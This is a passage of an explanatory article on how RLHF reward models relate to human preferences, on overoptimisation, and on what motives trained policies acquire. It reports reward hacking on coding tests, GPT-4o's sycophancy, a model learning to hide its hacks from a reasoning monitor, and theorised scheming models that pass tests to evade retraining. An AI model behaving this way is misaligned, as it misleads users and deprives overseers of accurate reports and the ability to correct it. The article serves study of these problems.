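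Each aim needs its own test. A chatbot can produce many views without covering the ones people hold, and it can respond to a label such as "older voters" with a stereotype. Matching overall percentages can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match the overall figure of 50 percent.

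Developers can train a model directly to present several defensible views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to do this, where an earlier system used a main model, several community-specific models and a summariser.

Another approach is to predict each rater's judgments separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that existing methods are more accurate for people who agree more with everyone else, and found no significant benefit from having more of a person's ratings. The people a pooled score serves worst may therefore gain least from separate predictions, although the study was correlational.

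### What the starting model contributes

Engineers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model to output a score. In the study that computed an implicit reward between Gemma and Llama, Christian and colleagues asked whether the reward model keeps any of the original model's leanings.

They took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on the Llama 3 family. They wrote 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing ever in one word and half for the worst. Then they recorded how each model ranked one-word answers from a list that psychologists had compiled and validated. Some of the words concern agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Others concern communion, meaning relationships with other people, such as "love" and "friends".

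For the "best thing" prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" prompts, as expected if the rankings reflect something like approval. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. The Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

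The clearest case is a pair of reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, that one developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love".

Public reward models differ in size and training method as well as in their starting model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, used identical data and settings for both, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

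A repeat of the experiment used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the others remained even with that many comparisons.

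Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method was designed to preserve the original models' ability to write text and may also have preserved their leanings, so the result does not show that the difference would persist after ordinary training at that scale.

Christian and colleagues also looked for the same difference without a reward model, by comparing implicit rewards. An implicit reward is the log ratio of the probabilities two models give a token, so it can be large even for tokens that neither model would ever write. A nonsense token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while "Freedom" going from 20 percent to 60 percent has only 1.1. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the nonsense token's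 score to almost zero and gives "Freedom" 0.44. To check this method, they trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority and were able to identify those words from the weighted scores.

In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, the highest-scoring token for the "greatest thing ever" prompt was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

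This shows that the difference exists before anyone trains a reward model. The models tested were the instruction-following versions, so the difference could still have come from the two companies' own preference training. But the small Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern in their word probabilities before that training, which suggests that it came from the original text data or other early choices. The phrase "value biases" is broader than the evidence, which mostly concerns one-word answers to odd questions. A model that tends to say "Love" might not favour caring behaviour in a long conversation.

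Ordinary comparisons between long answers probably contain little that would settle whether freedom is better than love. When the comparisons don't settle a question, the network's score can end training close to where it started. So the finding also does not mean that the reward models' scores contradict their raters' judgments.

### What accurate predictions show

The strongest evidence that reward models learn something real about people comes from tests on raters whose choices were left out of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the labellers they were trained on. They had therefore learned preferences that the labellers shared, not just individual quirks. A separate set of contractors, hired without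 the screening test, also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labellers did.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate any predictor can be, so an accuracy near 70 percent may be better than it sounds. The labellers agreed 73 percent of the time. If some comparisons were unanimous and the rest split evenly, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 73 percent of the time. If every comparison split raters to the same degree, the limit would be about 84 percent. Single labels are not enough to tell whether the reward models were close to the limit or had clear room to improve.

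The new raters came from the same vendors as the old ones, so the result does not extend to people in general. High accuracy also leaves much undetermined, since all ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested ranked in the leaderboard's top 40.

A reward model represents human preferences if this means that it predicts, well above chance, which of two answers people like its raters would pick on prompts like the ones they saw. That is an achievement, since nobody could write the formula by hand. But someone who reads the score as a measure of how much people care would wrongly cut the Pell Grant advice, and someone who reads it as the will of the majority would wrongly conclude that most raters prefer B to A.

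## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect score?

A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still lead to a bad policy. Engineers measure its accuracy on answers like the ones raters saw. Training then moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, which may include kinds too rare in the test data to have affected the measured accuracy.

### One wrong score in a thousand answers

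Suppose the reference model gives an odd type of answer with probability 0.001. This answer has a true value of 0, but the reward model scores it 10, perhaps because the raters never compared anything like it. Every other answer has a true value and a score of 1. The average error on the reference model's answers is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the reward model looks almost perfect.

With b equal to 1, the formula for the best policy gives the odd answer a weight of 0.001 × exp(10), or about 22.0, and all the others together a weight of 0.999 × exp(1), or about 2.7. After rescaling, the trained policy gives the odd answer about 89 percent of the time. Training has raised the average score from about 1 to about 9 but lowered the average true value from about 1 to 0.11.

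The KL penalty applied throughout, but it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Making the odd answer 890 times as likely adds about 6.8 to the log ratio, while each odd answer scores 9 points higher than an ordinary one.

Training could only do harm in this example because the reference model had no better answers for training to favour. Suppose instead that 10 percent of its answers are good, with a true value and score both equal to 3, and that the odd answer is as rare and as overrated as before. A larger b means a weaker penalty.

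| b | Share of odd answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.9% | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 2.07 | 1.36 |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 4.90 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 83.2% | 8.64 | 0.32 |

At first the policy gives more good answers and the true value rises. Then the odd answers replace the good ones and the true value falls. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Raising a proxy until the real thing gets worse is called overoptimisation. A developer who watched only the average score would see an improvement in every row.

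This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### When does a small error guarantee a good policy?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measured the harm by regret, the true value a policy loses compared with the best available policy. In the first example, the best policy never gives the odd answer and earns 1, so the trained policy's regret is 0.89.

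"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" proves that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, regret will be low even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The paper attributes this mainly to the way the policy's answers shift during training. Similar problems remain when engineers regularise the policy, for example with the KL penalty used in RLHF.

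The two results are compatible because the data determine what counts as a low enough error. If every type of answer makes up at least 0.001 of the test data, an average error of 0.01 allows an error of up to 10 on any one type. An average error of 0.0001 would allow only 0.1, too little to make the odd answer look better than the others. An engineer might achieve that for a task with a few thousand possible answers.

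Language models have far more possible answers. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10^30. To rule out an error of 1 on that answer, the average error would have to be below about 10^-30, and no test set could establish that. Engineers have to hope that a reward model which scores common answers correctly also scores similar rare ones correctly.

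A stronger penalty helps only if it is strong enough for the worst error, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the odd answer in the first example were ten times rarer but had a score of 100. The average error would still be 0.01, but keeping the odd answer to 1 percent of the policy's output would require a b of about 0.047. At that setting, if one answer deserves 2 points more than another, training raises the ratio of their probabilities by only about 10 percent, so the penalty would also prevent most of the useful learning.

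The theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reward models fail in this way.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracing the whole curve with human raters would have been too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth.

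The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against these proxies using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

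Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

α reflects how fast optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The constants differ between the two methods. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. On the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

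The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. They were less confident in the reinforcement learning curve at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them did less damage. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. In one check, using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

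Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty had the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like early stopping. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the true score falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because noise accounts for half of the difference. The proxy overstates the improvement, but picking higher-scoring answers still gives better answers on average. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification by David Manheim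 and Scott Garrabrant.

They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy score stops tracking the true score on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where extra words no longer help. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

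The same classification includes adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes later models that subverted the tests in coding tasks instead of solving the tasks. A smooth curve fitted to small changes in a policy may not predict when a model will find such a loophole.

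### What later studies confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which fit the policy directly to recorded choices. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Another simple curve fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not stop overoptimisation.

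Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation reached.

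This peak rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that rule accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation between training runs, against 57.1 percent for a straight line. The plain logarithm accounted for 99.0 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically. The pattern also held when the researchers added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels.

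They derived the rule from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain ≤ s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The possible gain is limited by the smaller of K, the distance the policy is allowed to move, and the information in the comparison data, measured by the logarithm of the amount of data. When K is smaller, the gain can grow with the square root of K, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks harm. A developer should therefore increase K only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows.

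With p set to 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's limit by about 24 percent. A company trying to avoid overoptimisation by collecting more of the same kind of comparison would need an enormous number of them.

Neither study used human judgements as the ground truth. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy. They list human preferences and real policy training as next steps.

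### A chatbot that flattered its users

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward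 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If feedback makes up 20 percent of the total, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. At 30 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the policy towards flattery.

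OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their measures, so the trial shared a bias with the new reward. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

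In this case OpenAI changed the score, whereas Gao and colleagues optimised harder against a fixed one. The company presents its explanation as an early assessment and thinks other changes, such as those to memory, may have contributed. Still, the incident shows that people's recorded approval can be a poor guide to what they want from a chatbot. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

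### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

In October 2026, Google reported a clearer experiment that happened by accident. In a training run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as altering a test instead of fixing the code. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

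*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The first number is misleading. Suppose the hacks themselves increased by the same 26 percent. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 went unmentioned and 89 were open. By the end there would have been 126, of which about 46 were unmentioned and 80 open. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10 percent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

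The penalty used mentions of shortcuts as a proxy for taking them. A policy can lower that penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning, but only the second keeps the reward that shortcuts earn. Training would therefore favour the second whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because ordinary training can also increase hacking.

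The result agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. But when OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to some of its reward calculations, it found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with that analysis. The harm from such a mistake probably depends on how strongly and for how long the reward acts on the reasoning.

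### Can developers keep the gap small?

Defenders of these methods can reply that developers know about overoptimisation and can limit it by stopping training early, collecting fresh comparisons and building better reward models.

The experiments provide good support for early stopping. In the table above, stopping at a b of 0.5 captures nearly all of the available gain, and the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted were regular enough to predict where the gold score would peak for reward models of different sizes. When they compared two policies, the larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller's, so the larger policy did not need to be stopped much earlier.

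However, a developer has to know when the true value starts to fall, which requires a measure without the proxy's faults. The researchers had the gold score. OpenAI had misleading user reactions and sound expert impressions, but it overruled the experts.

Collecting new comparisons after training directly addresses the shift that Fluri and colleagues identified. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers in the first example. The odd answer would appear about 20 times among those 20,000 answers before training and about 17,800 times after it, so a new round of comparisons would expose the mistake almost at once.

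Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model before each round of optimisation. If k rounds cover the same total distance d as a single round, the final gold score is higher by β d log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for very large k, because it would predict unlimited gains, and the researchers did not test it. But it gives a reason to expect several short rounds to do better than one long one.

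Better reward models also help, but progress is slow if it comes only from adding more comparisons of the same kind. Engineers can also combine several reward models, so that an answer has to score well on more than one. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, because models built in similar ways can share the same errors. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that a non-trivial proxy is completely safe to optimise only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

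All three remedies work best when people can recognise a bad answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment left out the gap between what raters choose and what they intend. They mention an early system, trained on human feedback to control a robotic hand, that learned to place the hand so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The people watching approved, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the same trick.

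Flattery raises the same difficulty, because a user who enjoys it will give it another thumbs-up, which reinforces the error. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o incident by adding tests for sycophancy and by allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good. Those tests can catch flattery because someone decided in advance that it was wrong, regardless of how users rated it.

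## Does a policy come to want what it was rewarded for?

The flattering version of GPT-4o scored well partly because its reward was wrong. But even a reward that is always right doesn't determine what a policy will aim at, because training responds to what the policy did, and several motives can lead to the same action. A cashier may give correct change because he is honest or because there is a camera over the till, and a bonus for correct change rewards him either way. "Motive" here means whatever inside the policy steers its choices towards one outcome rather than another, whether or not a network can literally want something.

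### The agent that ran right

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to start at the left of each level, get past enemies and obstacles, and reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, which was exactly the reward they intended. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

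The trained agent reached the coin reliably. Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. It isn't reward hacking, because an agent that runs past the coin earns no reward.

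Counting coins can hide an agent's failure to seek them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent made no effort to find the coin, and its small advantage may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent can move left or right, and its score for moving right is

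score = w₁ × coin + w₂ × end

where "coin" is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The end of the level is always to the right, and the network detects it more easily, so "end" is always 3. The chance of moving right is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). Both weights start at zero. Each time the agent moves right and earns the reward, a standard training method raises w₁ in proportion to 1 and w₂ in proportion to 3.

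The second weight therefore stays three times as large as the first and multiplies a signal three times as strong, so the end of the level contributes nine times as much to the score as the coin does. By the time the score reaches 4, the agent moves right 98 percent of the time. If someone then puts the coin behind the agent, the score drops only to 3.2, and the agent still moves right 96 percent of the time. The end of the level dominates the score because it was easier for the network to detect, even though the reward never favoured it over the coin.

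Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training didn't distinguish between those goals.

Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

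It can even be unclear which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had both a policy and a value function. The value function gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. So the policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, and neither had learned to favour the coin.

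### How much variety is enough?

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it.

It is hard to know what to vary. If only one level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere unusual, an agent that runs right and always misses it there still collects 99.9 percent of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is vulnerable to this problem when situations in which two goals call for different actions are rare enough.

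The paper proposes minimising the policy's worst expected regret instead. In the example, running right has a tiny average regret but loses all the reward in the unusual levels, so this method would concentrate training on them. It is provably robust under the paper's assumptions, but the training process still has to be able to produce those levels. That is fairly easy when it means choosing where to put a coin, but harder for a chatbot, because someone would have to think of the situations in which honesty and courtesy call for different answers, or in which an honest answer displeases whoever is checking it.

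### Goals in language models

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed that the problem can arise without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about simple sums. Each sum contained two unknown quantities, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?" It behaved as though its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

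Shah and colleagues say behaviour is consistent with a goal if someone can view it as performing a task well. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it. The definition is therefore easy to apply, but an example of goal misgeneralisation is not, by itself, evidence of a motive inside the network.

They also list InstructGPT, which was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but could behave as though its goal was to be informative even when that was harmful. This case is less clear than the coin, because labellers were told to put helpfulness first in the training data, so the model may have learned what it was taught.

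Companies train chatbots in several stages, so motives from an early stage might affect what they learn later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with simple agents in mazes. They trained 12 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained copies on second objects, for a total of 108 agents. Finally, they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

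The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, using the formula that reward models use for raters' choices. For 89.73 percent of the pairs held out from the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that no longer brought any reward. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce quite different preferences. These were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, so the details may not carry over to chatbots. Still, someone who knew only the final reward would have mispredicted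 what the agent went on to pursue.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

None of these agents seemed to pursue reward itself. Many people had expected that a sufficiently capable agent would do so and would eventually try to seize control of the mechanism that delivered it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this expectation was mistaken in two senses.

The first is Turner's prediction that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls such an agent a "reward optimizer", meaning that it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

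The second is a claim about what a reward is. People often read a reward function as a list of how good various outcomes are. Turner thinks it is better understood as a tool for changing the network, which "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, makes this easy to see. After an action, it changes the network's weights by

change = step size × reward × gradient of log p(action)

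The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Turner's main example is a robot that gets a reward when a person presses a button after it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies up, computations about rubbish drive its behaviour, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot may work out that the button controls its training. Turner doubts that it would then press the button, because doing so would make it care about pressing buttons, and much less rubbish would end up in bins.

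Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for going to red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things, such as food and friendship.

The argument about selection convincingly shows that we can't infer that an agent wants reward just because training rewarded it. But it doesn't show that the agent wants something else, since an agent that wants reward would also earn it. Turner's prediction therefore also depends on the claim that training will usually strengthen computations about the task before any about reward. He noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when the agent starts out as a language model. In 2023 he added that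 the essay addresses "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without building a separate model of its environment.

### Agents that plan

That restriction matters because some systems are built to plan. A model-based agent predicts where each course of action would lead and chooses the best. If it ranks the predicted outcomes directly by their reward, reward is its target by design. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser.

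But many planning systems score predicted futures with a learned value function, which may reflect the wrong goal. A planner that used the CoinRun agent's value function would go to the wall and stop there.

Critics also pointed out that a model-free method can produce a policy that plans. One of them gave the example of a network choosing between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it even after the experimenter moves the reward to the other lever. A network with a memory of its past rewards can switch levers after a few failures, without further training.

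*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes experiments in which researchers trained networks with memory on series of related tasks, giving them their last action and reward as inputs. The networks developed their own learning procedure, which could be very different from the one used to train them. In one experiment, a network trained by a model-free method behaved as though it were planning with a model.

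In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of such a network, an agent that had also learned by a model-free method and played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found representations of plans, and altering these changed the agent's behaviour accordingly. The agent also did better when it had extra time to compute before acting.

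So Turner's restriction to policy-gradient methods doesn't rule out planning agents, though such agents may not plan for reward. The Sokoban agent planned where to push boxes. The network with the levers did respond to reward, but getting the reward was its whole task, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would choose the reward or the task if they required different actions.

### Does cheating show that a model wants reward?

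By 2025, language models were regularly cheating on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Many readers thought this proved Turner wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two things. One, usually called specification gaming, is satisfying the stated requirements in an unintended way. The other is trying to increase the reward for its own sake, perhaps by tampering with the program that calculates it. He thought nearly all the observed cases were of the first kind.

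Turner pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its tasks. The model could then rewrite its own reward function, and did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered, but a model could care about reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score well. Turner acknowledged that researchers lacked a reliable test for whether a model does this.

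A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If the model writes that an action will get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. Or it may want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner also withdrew one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would learn to care about its task before it knew anything about rewards. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already been trained on text about rewards and about AI systems that seek them, so they may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking models more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

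### Which motives survive training?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) tries to combine these possibilities in one framework. It treats a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what the model does. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. To predict which patterns will last, the paper draws a causal graph from a model's actions to the influence its motives have after training.

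For a coding agent, whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, the main path is roughly:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term consequences

A motive can aim at any point on this path, and pursuing that aim may or may not increase the motive's own influence. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that could gain as much influence as possible this way.

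| Kind of motive | What it aims at | Why training keeps it | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, or something closely tied to being selected | It does whatever scores well | Continues to do what seems to be rewarded |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that needs influence after training | It scores well in order to keep that influence | Tries to gain power |
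| A "kludge" of narrow drives | Passing tests, pleasing the reward model and so on | Each drive scores well where it applies | Depends on the drives |

All three could write identical code throughout training. One would pass a test because passing brings reward, another because failing might get it retrained before it could pursue its long-term goal, and the third because it has a habit of passing tests. A policy with the motive the developer intended, such as following instructions, would do equally well if the reward were perfect. When the reward is flawed, that policy is at a disadvantage because it forgoes the points available for cheating.

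Mallen and Shlegeris list other influences on which motive a policy ends up with, but these favour different motives, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than dozens of specific ones. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which might make scheming more likely. On the other hand, narrow drives need less reasoning, so they are faster. The text a model learned from before reinforcement learning may also favour the motive its developer intended.

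Varied training might also favour reward-seeking, because in an unfamiliar task a model with only narrow drives may have none that applies, while a reward-seeking model can work out what would score well. This is possible even though varying the coin's position corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour. But if a developer uses only a handful of reward functions, one narrow drive for each may be enough.

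Developers also test models before releasing them. They could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. Mallen and Shlegeris call this an "honest test". A model that only wants reward should accept, and the developers would then retrain it. A schemer should refuse, because accepting would risk its later influence. So this test could remove reward-seeking models but leave schemers in place.

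The framework may be too flexible. Mallen and Shlegeris note that it can describe any behaviour by giving the model a separate motive for each thing it does. Implicit rewards have the same weakness, since every policy is optimal for some reward. A motive is informative only if it predicts behaviour in situations other than the ones used to infer it.

The framework also works less well when the order of events matters. A model caught using a shortcut early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. In a May 2026 follow-up, Mallen wrote that the framework leaves out how a model's reflection and deliberation might change its motives, and that this "might be the dominant cause" of them.

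### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If reward-seeking and well-intentioned models behave alike in training, researchers need a situation in which they would behave differently. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an attempt to create such a situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output.

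Models sometimes recognise a test when the prompt states the grader's preferences. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established facts but never showed a model acting on them.

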